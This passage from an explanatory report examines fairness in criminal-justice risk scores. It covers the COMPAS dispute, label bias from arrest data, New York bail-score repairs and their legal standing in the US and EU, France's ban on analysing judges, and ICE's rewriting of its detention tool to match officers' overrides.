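In Broward, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. Because these rates differed, only a perfect tool could have had equal PPV (the share of high-scoring defendants who were arrested again) and equal error rates for both groups. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping PPV equal would require the tool to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again, compared with 28% in ProPublica's data. The alternative is to use a different cut-off for each race, but then defendants with the same score can be treated differently.

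Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise another objection to false positive rates: they depend on how risk is spread within a group. Suppose groups A and B both have an average risk of 25%. Half of group A has a risk of 10% and half has a risk of 40%, while everyone in group B has a risk of 25%. A court that detains anyone with a risk above 30% will jail half of group A and nobody in group B. The false positive rate is then 40% for group A and zero for group B, even though the court applied the same threshold to everyone.

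Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that calibration can mislead too. Suppose group B has the same mix as group A, but a developer who wants to protect group B ignores the facts that separate its higher-risk members from its lower-risk ones and gives them all 25%. The scores are still calibrated in both groups. The court still jails half of group A and nobody in group B, but this time the difference is discrimination. Northpointe's answer to ProPublica was good evidence of what a COMPAS score meant in Broward, but it couldn't rule out this kind of design.

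### An arrest is not an offence

Both sides used a new arrest as the measure of reoffending. If police catch one group more often than another, neither side's test works as intended.

Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 400 commit a new offence. Police arrest 75% of the offenders in group A and 50% in group B, so the recorded reoffending rates are 30% and 20%. Now take a risk score at which 30% of the people in each group have a new arrest. The score passes the company's test because the arrest rate is the same in both groups. But if police arrest offenders with that score at the same 75% and 50% rates, 40% of the people with that score in group A have reoffended, compared with 60% in group B.

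When reoffending is measured by arrests, ProPublica's test can make a tool look biased against the group that police watch less. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who reoffend, but police arrest 300 of them in group A and only 200 in group B. A tool flags 400 people in each group, including 260 of the reoffenders. Its true false positive rate is 23% in both groups (140 of 600). Measured by arrests, the rate is 29% in group A (205 of 700) and 34% in group B (270 of 800), because more of group B's flagged reoffenders were never arrested.

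Chouldechova acknowledged that arrests miss some reoffending, and warned that tests like hers could mislead if offenders in one group were more likely to be caught. FBI figures for 2015 show that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some of the people in Broward with no new arrest had probably reoffended.

The gap between arrests and offending varies by crime, and the evidence for it is strongest for drugs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests, which is nearly three times as many arrests per user as for everyone else. Differences in who deals drugs might explain part of this disparity, but a Seattle study used surveys and observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that where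 police concentrated their efforts led to higher arrest rates for Black dealers. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) describes that study and another that used mobile phone movement to measure how fast people drove. Ticketing still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for actual speeding.

The evidence of racial bias in arrests is weaker for violent crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a meta-analysis finding that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones, but it covers only people who were already suspects. They also argue that Black people's share of arrests for violent crime does not match their share of convictions. However, the arrest figures are from 2015 and the conviction figures from 2006, and prosecutors or witnesses, as well as police, could cause such a difference.

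COMPAS's general recidivism score is therefore more exposed to label bias than a score for violence alone would be, since it covers any new misdemeanor or felony. ProPublica's count included driving with an expired licence. But violent arrests are rare and hard to predict. Of the people whom COMPAS's violence score marked as likely to commit a violent crime, 20% were later charged with one.

Whether an arrest is the wrong label also depends on what the prediction is for. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) describes a project that helped the Los Angeles City Attorney's office predict which people with repeated misdemeanor cases would have a new case within six months. The office wanted to plan treatment or other social services in advance, and had time to do this for perhaps 150 people. A plan would take effect only if the person returned with a new case, so a new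 case was the right thing to predict, whether or not policing had been fair. A judge deciding on bail, however, wants to know whether someone is a danger to the public, and an arrest is only a substitute for that.

### When an extra input makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model every available input can make its predictions worse when the label is biased. Developers often do this because they assume training will give useless inputs little or no weight.

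Suppose two people have three past arrests each, but police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first lives and for a quarter where the second lives. The first has probably committed 6 offences and the second 12. If the average person in either place commits 8, and people tend to move halfway towards that average in the next period, the first will commit 7 offences and the second 10. But the first will be arrested 3.5 times on average and the second 2.5 times. A model given only their past arrests rates them equally. A model that also uses where they live predicts arrests better, but it rates the less active offender as riskier.

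The general rule concerns an extra input Z, the inputs X already in the model, the true outcome Y and the recorded label Y′. For models that are linear in Z, a developer should leave Z out if

Cov(Y, Z | X) and Cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs.

In the example, among people with the same arrest record, those living in the heavily policed area tend to have more future arrests but commit fewer future offenses. Extra information helps, as is usually advised, when the label's errors are random and unrelated to the inputs.

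A developer can calculate a feature's covariance with arrests from the records, but has to assume its covariance with offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county to compare a model based on age and past arrests with one that also included whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. They simulated reoffending because nobody knew who had really reoffended. The simpler model did better when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and record, and the fuller model did better when they assumed that such people offended sufficiently more. The result can help a county think about which model to use, but it doesn't establish which would work better there.

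They had better data on health care, where developers often predict a patient's medical costs as a substitute for medical need. This understates the need of Black patients because they have had less access to care. A model given 128 facts about current health found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases than a model that was also given past costs and demographic details, for 150 inputs in total. The first model also enrolled more Black patients in the care programme, regardless of the number of places.

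In criminal justice, neighbourhood is the most obvious input to suspect of bias. The Dutch tool OXREC used a neighbourhood score, which might have made its predictions of people's behaviour less accurate even if they matched the records better.

### What COMPAS learned from

The exact COMPAS model is a trade secret, but the outcome it is trained to predict is publicly known to be a new offence, not a judge's decision. In a 2009 validation study, the company counted an arrest as a new offence if it involved fingerprints and a filed charge.

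COMPAS was not trained on the Broward files, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call them its training data. ProPublica collected scores that the finished tool had given to people in 2013 and 2014, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the company had not trained it specifically for Broward. The files can show how the scores performed there, but not what bias was in the original data or how much of it the tool picked up.

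The gap in false positive rates is not evidence that COMPAS copied prejudiced judges. Judges could have affected the scores through the criminal records used as inputs, and affected later arrests by keeping some defendants in jail, but ProPublica's analysis doesn't isolate either effect. It also doesn't show whether the scores made Broward's judges harsher, because it compared scores with arrests, not with bail decisions.

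The case is more informative about police. Given the difference in recorded arrest rates, Chouldechova's formula accounts for much of what ProPublica found. The question of bias depends on why those rates differed, and neither side had data on that. Unequal policing, a real difference in offending or some of each would produce the same figures.

### Does fairness cost public safety?

The same uncertainty affects claims about how much making a tool fairer would increase crime. Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own model on 3,377 Broward defendants to predict arrests for violent crime, then compared rules that each detained 30% of them. Using risk alone meant detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Requiring equal detention rates increased the estimated amount of violent crime committed by released defendants by 9%, and requiring equal false positive rates increased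 it by 7%.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue in an August 2026 paper that such estimates overstate the increase in crime because they measure it in arrests. Their reasoning is sound. In the example where 40% of each group offends, if a court releases ten people from group A instead of ten from group B, the recorded rates of 30% for group A and 20% for group B would imply one more offence, but the true number doesn't change.

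Their experiments support this argument much less than they suggest. They trained a standard model to imitate COMPAS's scores, then adjusted it until it rated Black people and others high risk at nearly the same rate. They tested both versions against new arrests, after correcting the fault that Barenstein had found. About 35% of the people in this test had a new arrest, compared with 45% in ProPublica's sample. The paper's tables use "positive" to mean low risk, which is easy to misread, so the results below treat high risk as positive.

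| | Standard model | Equal-rates model |
|---|---|---|
| Black people rated high risk (of 621) | 218 | 14 |
| Other people rated high risk (of 623) | 82 | 9 |
| Rated high risk, among 803 with no new arrest | 90 | 3 |
| Rated low risk, among 441 with a new arrest | 231 | 421 |

The adjusted model achieves equality by rating almost nobody as high risk. It is right about 65.9% of people, while a rule that called everyone low risk would be right about 64.5%. A correction for biased arrests should mainly help the group that police arrest too often, but here high ratings fell by about nine-tenths for everyone else too. The model also gives low ratings to 190 more people who were arrested again. This does no harm only if nearly all of those arrests involved no real offence, but uneven policing mostly means that other people also offended and weren't caught.

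A second experiment aimed to equalise error rates. Among people with no new arrest, the share rated high risk fell from 27% to 8% for Black people and from 10% to 3% for others, while accuracy, measured by new arrests, fell only from 76.5% to 75.9%. Black people with no new arrest were still nearly three times as likely as others to be rated high risk. The adjusted model also gave about half as many high ratings overall, so a standard model with a stricter cut-off might have done just as well.

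The paper also claims that AI models amplify the bias in their data. Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a higher-risk COMPAS score, and 2.7 times as likely to get that rating from the model that imitated COMPAS. The larger gap is in the imitation's ratings and doesn't show that COMPAS itself widened anything. A model can widen a gap by turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers, as the invented example of a predicted judge showed.

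Its third claim is that race causes Black people's scores to be 12% to 19% higher than those of similar people of other races. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables doesn't include prior arrests or convictions. COMPAS uses a person's criminal record, and Black defendants in Broward were more likely to have prior arrests, so such a gap could appear even if the tool considered only criminal records.

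Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument depends on how far biased arrests distorted the ratings, which their paper doesn't measure. They accept that a fairness adjustment could overcorrect. By their reasoning, it involves no trade-off only if it shifts the ratings no further than biased arrests had distorted them. The estimates of 7% and 9% used arrests for violent crime, where the evidence of such distortion is weakest. Their case would be a good deal stronger for a score built on drug arrests.

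Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend collecting a better measure of the true outcome for a small sample or, if that is impossible, repeating the analysis under a range of assumptions. For Broward, the second option would mean recalculating the loss from each fairness rule at several assumed arrest rates for Black and white offenders, and reporting how unequal policing would have to be for that loss to disappear.

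## New York bail scores: removing bias carried by criminal records

Because New York assigns bail judges almost at random, researchers can estimate how far criminal records raise the risk scores of Black defendants who are no riskier than white ones. ProPublica's files on COMPAS scores don't allow this estimate.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) used the same 595,186 cases in which they had measured discrimination by the city's judges. They trained a gradient boosted decision tree, like the XGBoost models in the Pennsylvania study, on released defendants to predict who would miss court or be rearrested. Its 38 inputs covered the charge, the criminal record and facts such as age, but not race, ethnicity or gender. They then scored all defendants, including those judges had jailed. The algorithm recommended release for the 73% with the lowest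 scores, the same share that judges had released.

It recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Between defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 7.9 points, or 76% of the total. (The summary of Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's 2020 working paper rounds these figures to 8 points and 77%.)

The calculation is like the one for judges, but it also needs the share of each group whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. The researchers estimated this by extending the judges' results to a release rate of 100%, as they had done for average risk. Their published averages are enough to reconstruct the result approximately:

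| Per 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for release | 784 | 680 |
| Recommended for release, and would commit misconduct | 226 | 213 |
| Would commit misconduct if everyone were free | 346 | 436 |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release rate among those who would not | 85% | 83% |

Most of the gap is in the fourth row, which covers people who would commit misconduct. Among people who would not, the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The algorithm therefore comes close to meeting the standard that computer scientists call equality of opportunity, which requires only that a tool treat reliable people alike. Arnold and colleagues count both rows because, among defendants who would commit misconduct, white defendants went free far more often than Black defendants.

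The judges' gap was 4.2 points by the same measure, so the tool did worse than the judges even though its training labels were not judges' decisions. This need not contradict Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, who found that an algorithm could reduce racial disparities in New York. Their algorithm predicted only missed hearings, and they measured disparity differently.

By the test that Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, the New York algorithm was instead too harsh to white defendants. About 56% of the white defendants it would detain and 70% of the Black defendants it would detain would have committed misconduct, though these estimates are imprecise. As in Broward, the two tests conflict because the groups' estimated rates of misconduct differ.

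Arnold and colleagues also built a simple score from most of the PSA's inputs, substituting a prior arrest for prior incarceration and leaving out pending charges, which their data lacked. Among people with equal misconduct potential, this score still had a gap of 6.7 points, 74% of its raw gap, so the complexity of the model wasn't the cause.

### How an input carries a gap into a score

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, traced the gap to individual inputs. The paper, which a journal published in 2025, deals with linear scores, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. For a score of this kind, the gap between two groups at equal misconduct potential is

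Δ = Σ Γₖβₖ

Here βₖ is the weight on input k, and Γₖ (gamma) is the gap in that input between the groups among people with the same misconduct potential. The formula multiplies the two for each input and adds up the products.

In an invented example, everyone starts with a score of 30%. A prior felony conviction adds 20 percentage points, and being over 40 subtracts 10. The table compares members of two groups with the same misconduct potential.

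| Input | Group A | Group B | Γ | β | Γ × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior felony conviction | 30% | 40% | 0.10 | +20 points | +2.0 points |
| Over 40 | 20% | 25% | 0.05 | −10 points | −0.5 points |

The average score is 34% in group A and 35.5% in group B. The 1.5-point difference is the sum of the last column. Group B's longer records raise its average score, and its slightly older members lower it a little. An input adds to the difference only if it has a nonzero weight and its average differs between the groups.

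The New York score had 12 inputs: sex, two age bands, four kinds of charge, three kinds of prior conviction, and whether the person had previously been rearrested or missed court while awaiting trial. All 12 differed between Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential, although the evidence for drug charges was weaker. Nearly all raised Black defendants' scores relative to white defendants'. For example, before any adjustment for misconduct potential, 33% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants had a prior felony conviction.

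The average score was 34.1% for Black defendants and 31.1% for white defendants, a difference of 3 points. Between defendants with equal misconduct potential, the difference was 2.5 points. This is smaller than the 7.9 points in the earlier study because it is a difference in scores rather than release recommendations, and a cut-off can turn a small difference in scores into a larger one in recommendations.

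### What the gap can't tell

Arnold and colleagues give biased policing and prosecution as an example of why Black defendants could have more convictions than equally risky white defendants. *Compounding Injustice* (Laufer, 2019), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, finds evidence in Philadelphia court records that incarceration makes later convictions more likely, even after adjusting for the usual risk factors. If judges jail one group more readily, that may also lengthen the group's criminal records.

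But the formula would produce a gap even if nobody had been biased. Suppose two groups each have 100 defendants, and in both groups 40% of people with a conviction would miss court, compared with 20% of people without one. In group A, 25 people have a conviction, and in group B, 50 do. If a tool scores people with a conviction at 40% and everyone else at 20%, its scores exactly match the risk for each record. Yet among the people who would miss court, the average score is 28% in group A and 33% in group B. Among those who would appear, it is 24% in group A and 29% in group B.

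The gap arises because the tool predicts imperfectly. A reliable person in group B is more likely to have a conviction, and so to get the same score as less reliable people who have one.

Arnold and colleagues' measure detects a burden that falls more heavily on one group, but doesn't establish who or what caused it. They deliberately define discrimination this way, following the legal idea of disparate impact. Someone who considers a score fair whenever it is accurate for each record would reject that definition and object to removing the gap in this example. Removing the gap is easier to justify if police or prosecutors caused the difference in records.

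### Three ways to remove it

A change to the formula's inputs, its weights or the finished score can bring the 1.5-point gap in the first example to zero.

The first repair subtracts the gap from each input for members of group B. A conviction then counts as 0.9 instead of 1, and having none counts as −0.1. Being over 40 counts as 0.95, and being younger counts as −0.05. These numbers don't describe any one person, but they make the groups' averages equal at the same misconduct potential. The developer then retrains the score on the adjusted inputs. The total gap is zero whatever the new weights are, because every Γ is zero.

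Developers have long used a cruder adjustment that removes the whole average difference between groups. Suppose 45% of group B and 30% of group A had convictions, but the gap was only 10 points between people with equal misconduct potential. The cruder adjustment would subtract all 15 points, including 5 that reflect a real difference in risk, and the groups would still be unequal at the same misconduct potential.

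The second repair keeps the inputs unchanged and uses the most accurate weights whose products add up to zero. In the example, a conviction might add 8 points instead of 20, and being over 40 might subtract 16 instead of 10. The conviction would then raise group B's average by 0.8 points relative to group A's, and age would lower it by 0.8. These weights raise the score of a young person with no record relative to that of an older person with a conviction, whichever group they belong to.

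The third repair subtracts 1.5 points from the score of everyone in group B. It is the simplest repair, and it also works for nonlinear scores, such as those from the decision-tree model in the 2021 study.

The first and third repairs are similar. Adjusting the inputs but keeping the old weights would lower every group B score by exactly 1.5 points, as the third repair does. The only difference is that the first repair chooses new weights after the adjustment. Both require knowing each new defendant's group. The second repair requires group membership only during training, to calculate the gaps, provided that race is not itself an input. It then scores everyone with the same formula.

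All three require Γ for each input, which depends on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Arnold and colleagues show that a developer can calculate Γ from a few averages, without guessing each person's behavior. One such average is the share of all defendants who both have a prior felony conviction and would commit misconduct if released. The researchers estimated these averages with the same extrapolation across judges.

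### Where the accuracy came from

The study tested the repairs on 567,687 New York cases that 265 judges handled between 2008 and 2013. Its conventional score learned only from released defendants. A second used the same inputs but corrected for the missing outcomes of people in jail. A third made the same correction and also adjusted the inputs.

| Score | Gap at equal misconduct potential | Error compared with the conventional score |
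|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 points | – |
| Corrected for missing outcomes | 2.7 points | 12.5% lower |
| Corrected, with adjusted inputs | 0 | 12.1% lower |

Correcting for selective labels made the score more accurate and left the gap almost unchanged. The correction changes the weights in the formula, but it can't change how many convictions Black and white defendants with equal misconduct potential already had. The inputs were therefore the main source of the gap in this score.

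The result also limits how much bias reversal could matter here. When judges release only the safest members of a group, a linear score with only 12 inputs, none of them race, has little ability to single out that group and lower its scores in response. A flexible model with many more inputs might be more able to do so.

Arnold and colleagues call the combined result a rare "free lunch" because the final score was both fairer and more accurate than the conventional one. The two improvements came from different steps. Correcting for missing outcomes reduced the error, while adjusting the inputs removed the gap but raised the error again slightly, by about half a percent. A court that already used a score corrected for missing outcomes would therefore lose a little accuracy by adjusting the inputs.

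The repaired score still used criminal records. It gave more weight than the conventional score to a prior misdemeanor conviction, and less to a previous missed hearing or a charge of drunk driving. The versions that constrained the weights or corrected the finished score were about equally accurate.

None of these scores predicts well. The study measured error as the average squared difference between each person's score and the outcome, counted as 1 for misconduct and 0 for none. The conventional score's error was 0.24, roughly the same as if every defendant had been given a score of 39%, the average risk in the researchers' earlier estimates. A 12% improvement on that is useful, but most of the uncertainty about any one defendant remains.

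### How much depends on the missing outcomes

The gap in the conventional score hardly depends on which curve the researchers extended. It is 2.4 points with a straight line and 2.7 with a quadratic curve. The gap in the corrected score is less certain. It ranges from 2.1 to 4.2 points depending on the curve, and the main estimate of 2.7 has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. The correction may therefore have changed discrimination more than the table suggests. When the researchers weighted misconduct by its cost to society, the correction appeared to halve the gap, but that estimate was too imprecise to be of much use.

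The zero in the table has no margin of error because the researchers used the same estimates of Γ to remove the gap and to check that it had gone. If those estimates are wrong, some of the gap remains. The accuracy gain has a similar weakness, since the researchers used the extrapolated averages both to set the corrected weights and to measure their error. Mistakes in the extrapolation would tend to make the corrected scores look more accurate than they are. Better evidence would come from a court that released some defendants at random and compared their scores with what they did after release.

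Another test suggests that courts without near-random assignment could still make the repair. The researchers estimated the gaps in the inputs from released defendants alone, as if nobody had been jailed, and used those estimates to adjust the score. By their best measure, this left a gap of only 0.2 to 0.4 points, depending on the repair. But New York's judges released nearly three-quarters of these defendants. The method might work less well in a court that jails most people, or where judges rely more on facts missing from the records.

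Even with no gap on average, a score could be too high for reliable Black defendants and too low for other Black defendants, with the two errors canceling out. A gap can also return when a court turns scores into yes-or-no recommendations. At New York's average detention rate, the conventional score led to release recommendations about 5% less often for Black defendants than for white defendants with equal misconduct potential. The repaired score made this gap small, but the formula doesn't guarantee eliminating it.

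Removing bias from a risk score does not guarantee unbiased decisions. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai recount that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first received risk scores, but came to rely on them less over time.

### Equal risk of what?

The gap also depends on what counts as misconduct. It was 1.1 points for a score that predicted only missed hearings and 2.4 points for one that predicted only rearrest. The difference is partly because fewer people miss court. In the 2020 working paper's data, about 15% of released defendants missed a hearing and 21% were rearrested. Relative to those rates, the gap is about 7% for missed hearings and 11% for rearrest. Under New York law, judges were to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, so the city had a legal as well as a statistical reason to prefer a score that predicted missed hearings.

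When rearrest is the label, "equal misconduct potential" means an equal likelihood of being arrested again, which differs from equal conduct if police catch one group more often. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 400 who would reoffend. In both groups, reoffenders average one past conviction and everyone else averages 0.5, so past convictions have the same relationship to reoffending in each group. Police catch 300 of the reoffenders in group B but only 200 in group A. The people with no new arrest then include 200 uncaught reoffenders in group A and 100 in group B, so they average 0.63 past convictions in group A and 0.57 in group B.

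The method would report a gap against group A where none exists. If police are quicker to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, the same error would understate the gap against Black defendants, so a repair based on it would correct too little. The method removes bias that enters through the inputs but treats the label as correct.

### American law: a gap or an explicit use of race

Arnold and colleagues say the legal standing of their repaired scores is unclear in the United States because two legal concerns conflict. The repair uses race, so it may count as disparate treatment, but leaving the score alone may produce a disparate impact, since Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with equal misconduct potential.

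The rules that many researchers propose for fair algorithms conflict in the same way. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) describe three: never use protected features such as race, make favourable decisions at equal rates across groups, and make errors at equal rates across groups. The New York repairs are meant to achieve something close to the third rule, but two of them break the first by using each defendant's race.

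There are historical reasons to keep race out of these formulas. Laufer recounts that a Californian risk score from the 1970s used race as one of only four factors. *Equal Protection under Algorithms* (Dobbie and Yang, 2020) reports that most lawyers now consider race a problematic and possibly unconstitutional input. Many tools leave out race, as well as employment and education, which are correlated with it.

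Dobbie and Yang think this approach fails. They tested algorithms on New York data and found that nearly all the commonly used ones disadvantage Black defendants through inputs that partly stand in for race. They proposed two algorithms that remove these proxy effects, and both would detain substantially fewer Black defendants. Removing proxy effects corrects less than Arnold and colleagues' method does. If a conviction predicts misconduct equally well in both groups, the weight an algorithm gives it may contain no proxy effect, but it can still produce a racial gap between defendants with the same misconduct potential.

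The legal reason to repair a score has recently weakened. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers recipients of federal funding, may apply to state and local courts. In a rule that took effect on 10 December 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI regulations. The National Law Review's *Justice Department Erases Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI Enforcement Regulations* (2025) explains that the change applies to state and local agencies with federal funding and that intentional discrimination remains unlawful. A court that depends on federal money now probably runs less legal risk by leaving a gap in its score than by using race to remove it.

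Decisions about university admissions show how judges might treat the three repairs. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that automatically gave extra points to applicants from certain minority groups. Taking a fixed number of points off every Black defendant's risk score looks much the same. Adjusting the inputs has a similar effect, though it is harder to see. According to *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, when the Court ruled against Harvard's use of race in admissions in 2023, it treated Title VI's ban on discrimination as equivalent to the Constitution's. Either repair would therefore probably face the same objection under Title VI as under the Constitution.

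Constraining the weights has a better chance of being upheld, because the court would apply one formula to everyone and would not need to know a defendant's race. But a developer would have chosen the weights to change a racial result. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* examines whether universities may adopt neutral policies for that kind of reason, and constrained weights would raise a similar question.

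Someone defending the repair could argue that it corrects a misleading measurement and gives nobody a preference. That argument is strong if biased policing produced the extra convictions, but weaker if the records are accurate and the gap comes from imperfect prediction. Γ can't distinguish these two cases, so to win, a court defending its repaired score might need separate evidence of how police and prosecutors had treated the people in the training data.

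### Europe: permission before duty

European law deals more directly with the data needed to find a gap. The EU's AI Act classes tools that assess a person's risk of reoffending as high-risk. Their developers will have to put measures in place to detect, prevent and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. But ethnicity is among the kinds of personal data that European law protects most strictly, so a developer could need information that it was not allowed to use. The Act originally addressed this problem with an exception in Article 10(5), which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025) analyses.

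The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced that exception with a wider one in a new Article 4a. The old exception covered only providers of high-risk systems. The new one also covers organisations that use such systems, as well as the providers and users of other AI. Under the conditions set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, an organisation may use sensitive data to find and correct bias only if:

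- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- it limits reuse of the data, controls who has access and keeps the data from other parties
- it deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if the retention period ends
- it records why using the data was strictly necessary.

These conditions suit some repairs better than others. To constrain the weights, a developer could use ethnicity data once to calculate the gaps, then delete it. Adjusting the inputs or the finished score requires the ethnicity of every new defendant for as long as the tool is in use, so it is hard to say when the developer has "corrected" the bias and must delete the data. Article 4a also governs only how data is handled, not whether a court may give two people with the same record different scores because of their ethnicity.

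IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. The permission to use sensitive data already applies, so that providers can prepare for duties that start later. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the deadlines for high-risk systems moved to 2027 and 2028. Risk tools for criminal justice fall under the earlier date, in December 2027. Until then, a developer may look for bias in such a tool under Article 4a, but the Act doesn't require it.

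Article 4a expressly creates no obligation to look for bias when an organisation only uses a tool. The Dutch probation service took no steps to measure whether OXREC discriminated. It could now use data on ethnicity to do so, if it met the conditions and somebody had recorded the data, but the article would not require it to.

### France and the judge's name

Measuring bias in New York also required knowing which judge had decided each case, another kind of sensitive information. In 2019, as part of a law that opened court decisions to the public, France banned reusing the identity data of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale contains this wording and lists the articles of the penal code that punish violations.

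The ban responded to worries about the profiling of individual judges. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* (pommedeterresautee) describes the debate. It was written by a developer connected with SupraLegem, a project that analysed French judgments. An official report warned that people could use such profiles to choose a favourable court or campaign against a judge, and that the public could lose confidence in the courts if outcomes seemed to depend on who was sitting. The developer had told officials that publishing judges' names would add nothing to his kind of analysis.

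The New York method requires knowing which judge decided each case. Without that information, researchers can't compare lenient and strict judges, extrapolate their results to the release of every defendant, or estimate Γ as Arnold and colleagues did. The French law covers analyses that have the "effect" of comparing judges, so it may apply even to researchers with good motives.

*The Judge Variable* (2025) describes an asylum study that compared three judges who granted asylum unusually often with three who rarely or never did. Claims by minors and LGBTQIA+ people went disproportionately to the stricter three, and succeeded much more often before the other judges. Some of that difference in success is expected because the researchers chose the judges by how often they granted asylum. The uneven assignment of cases is the more useful finding, since it could put vulnerable people at a disadvantage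 even if every judge treated all claimants alike. It would also undermine a comparison that relied on random assignment. Researchers can discover either problem only if they know which judge heard each case.

A compromise may be possible, because the New York method doesn't need names. Arnold and colleagues' data identified judges only by anonymous codes, which showed which cases had the same judge. French courts could give approved researchers similar codes and keep the list linking them to names. It is uncertain whether a code counts as "identity data" under the ban, and codes don't always hide a judge's identity. In a small court where one judge hears every bail case, the date and place of a decision would identify that judge. A later amendment in the Assemblée nationale called for a report on the risks of analysing court decisions, including that companies could work out who the judges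 were and rate them.

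## US immigration detention: a tool altered after its officers overrode it

A tool can come to reproduce its users' habits without being trained on their decisions, because its maintainers can rewrite its rules by hand. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports migrants, rewrote the rules of its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in this way. ICE began piloting the tool in Baltimore and Washington in July 2012 and had introduced it nationwide by the end of January 2013. Koulish and Evans write in *Punishing with Impunity* (2022) that the tool was meant to reduce detention by limiting it to people who might flee or pose a danger.

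The RCA is a set of scoring rules that officials wrote and that ICE officers, not judges, act on. In *Manipulating Risk*, Evans and Koulish (2020) reconstructed the rules from more than 1,700 pages of documents, which they had to sue the government to get. They also asked for the data behind the choice of risk factors and weights, but received none.

### From points to a recommendation

An officer first records any "special vulnerability", such as serious illness, pregnancy or having survived torture. The software then checks whether the law requires detention, as it does after certain convictions, and adds up two scores. The public safety score is based on how serious and how recent a person's criminal charges and convictions are, and on factors such as suspected gang membership. The flight risk score originally added points for past immigration violations and drug use, and subtracted points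 for family, a stable address, a work permit or a lawyer.

Each score puts the person in a low, medium or high band, and a table turns the two bands into a recommendation. The original options were to release the person, detain them but allow bond, detain them without bond, or let a supervisor decide. The officer notes any disagreement, and a supervisor then makes the decision. The supervisor must give a written reason for overriding the tool, but doesn't need one if the recommendation was to let a supervisor decide.

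Detainees whom the law doesn't require ICE to hold can ask an immigration judge to review the decision. But many have no lawyer to help them ask, and the judge doesn't see the RCA's result. Evans and Koulish conclude that the first recommendation often determines whether someone stays detained.

Luis, a hypothetical migrant, comes to ICE's attention when police charge him with driving without a licence. He was convicted of the same offence three years earlier. He entered the country long before 2014, has valid identification, and lives with his family, including a child who is a US citizen, at an address he has had for years. His flight risk is low under all three versions of the rules in the table.

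| Rules from | Public safety score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 4 (low) | Release |
| January 2014 | 4 (medium) | Supervisor decides |
| February 2015 | 0 (low) | Release |

In 2014, ICE lowered the maximum score for the low band from 4 points to 3. In 2015, it stopped giving points for minor traffic offences.

### What officers did with the first version

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, reviewed the tool's early use. Its report, *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015), counted 228,095 decisions between 30 July 2012 and the end of 2013. Officers overrode the RCA in 49,861 of them, or 21.9%. Excluding the 41,971 cases in which the tool made no recommendation, the rate is about 27%.

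ICE figures from early 2013, which Evans and Koulish obtained, compare the tool's recommendations with supervisors' decisions.

| | RCA recommended | Supervisors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Detain without bond | 47% | 76% |
| Detain, with bond | 33% | 15% |
| Release | 0.8% | 10% |
| No recommendation | 20% | – |

As Evans and Koulish stress, supervisors mostly used their discretion to detain people without bond. But supervisors also released about twelve times as many people as the tool recommended releasing.

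Some of the overrides also had a legal cause. The most common kind involved expedited removal, a procedure for deporting recent arrivals without a court hearing. The RCA recommended bond for these people, and supervisors changed that to detention without bond. The second most common kind involved drunk driving. Supervisors refused the bond the tool had recommended in roughly 30% of cases with a drunk driving charge or conviction. Some field offices never offered bond to anyone with drunk driving on their record.

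### Moving the rules towards the officers

In August 2013, ICE made the RCA recommend detention automatically in expedited removal cases. In January 2014, it revised the scoring much more widely. According to a memo to field offices, the revision was meant to bring the tool closer to ICE's priorities and to align it with "the actual Detain/Release decisions" that its users were making. ICE expected supervisors to override the tool less often as a result.

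ICE told the DHS Office of Inspector General that it had compared the tool's recommendations with its field officers' decisions for every crime category and flight risk factor. It used those decisions as labels, much as a developer does when building a model to predict judges' decisions, but it set the points by hand instead of having an algorithm set the weights.

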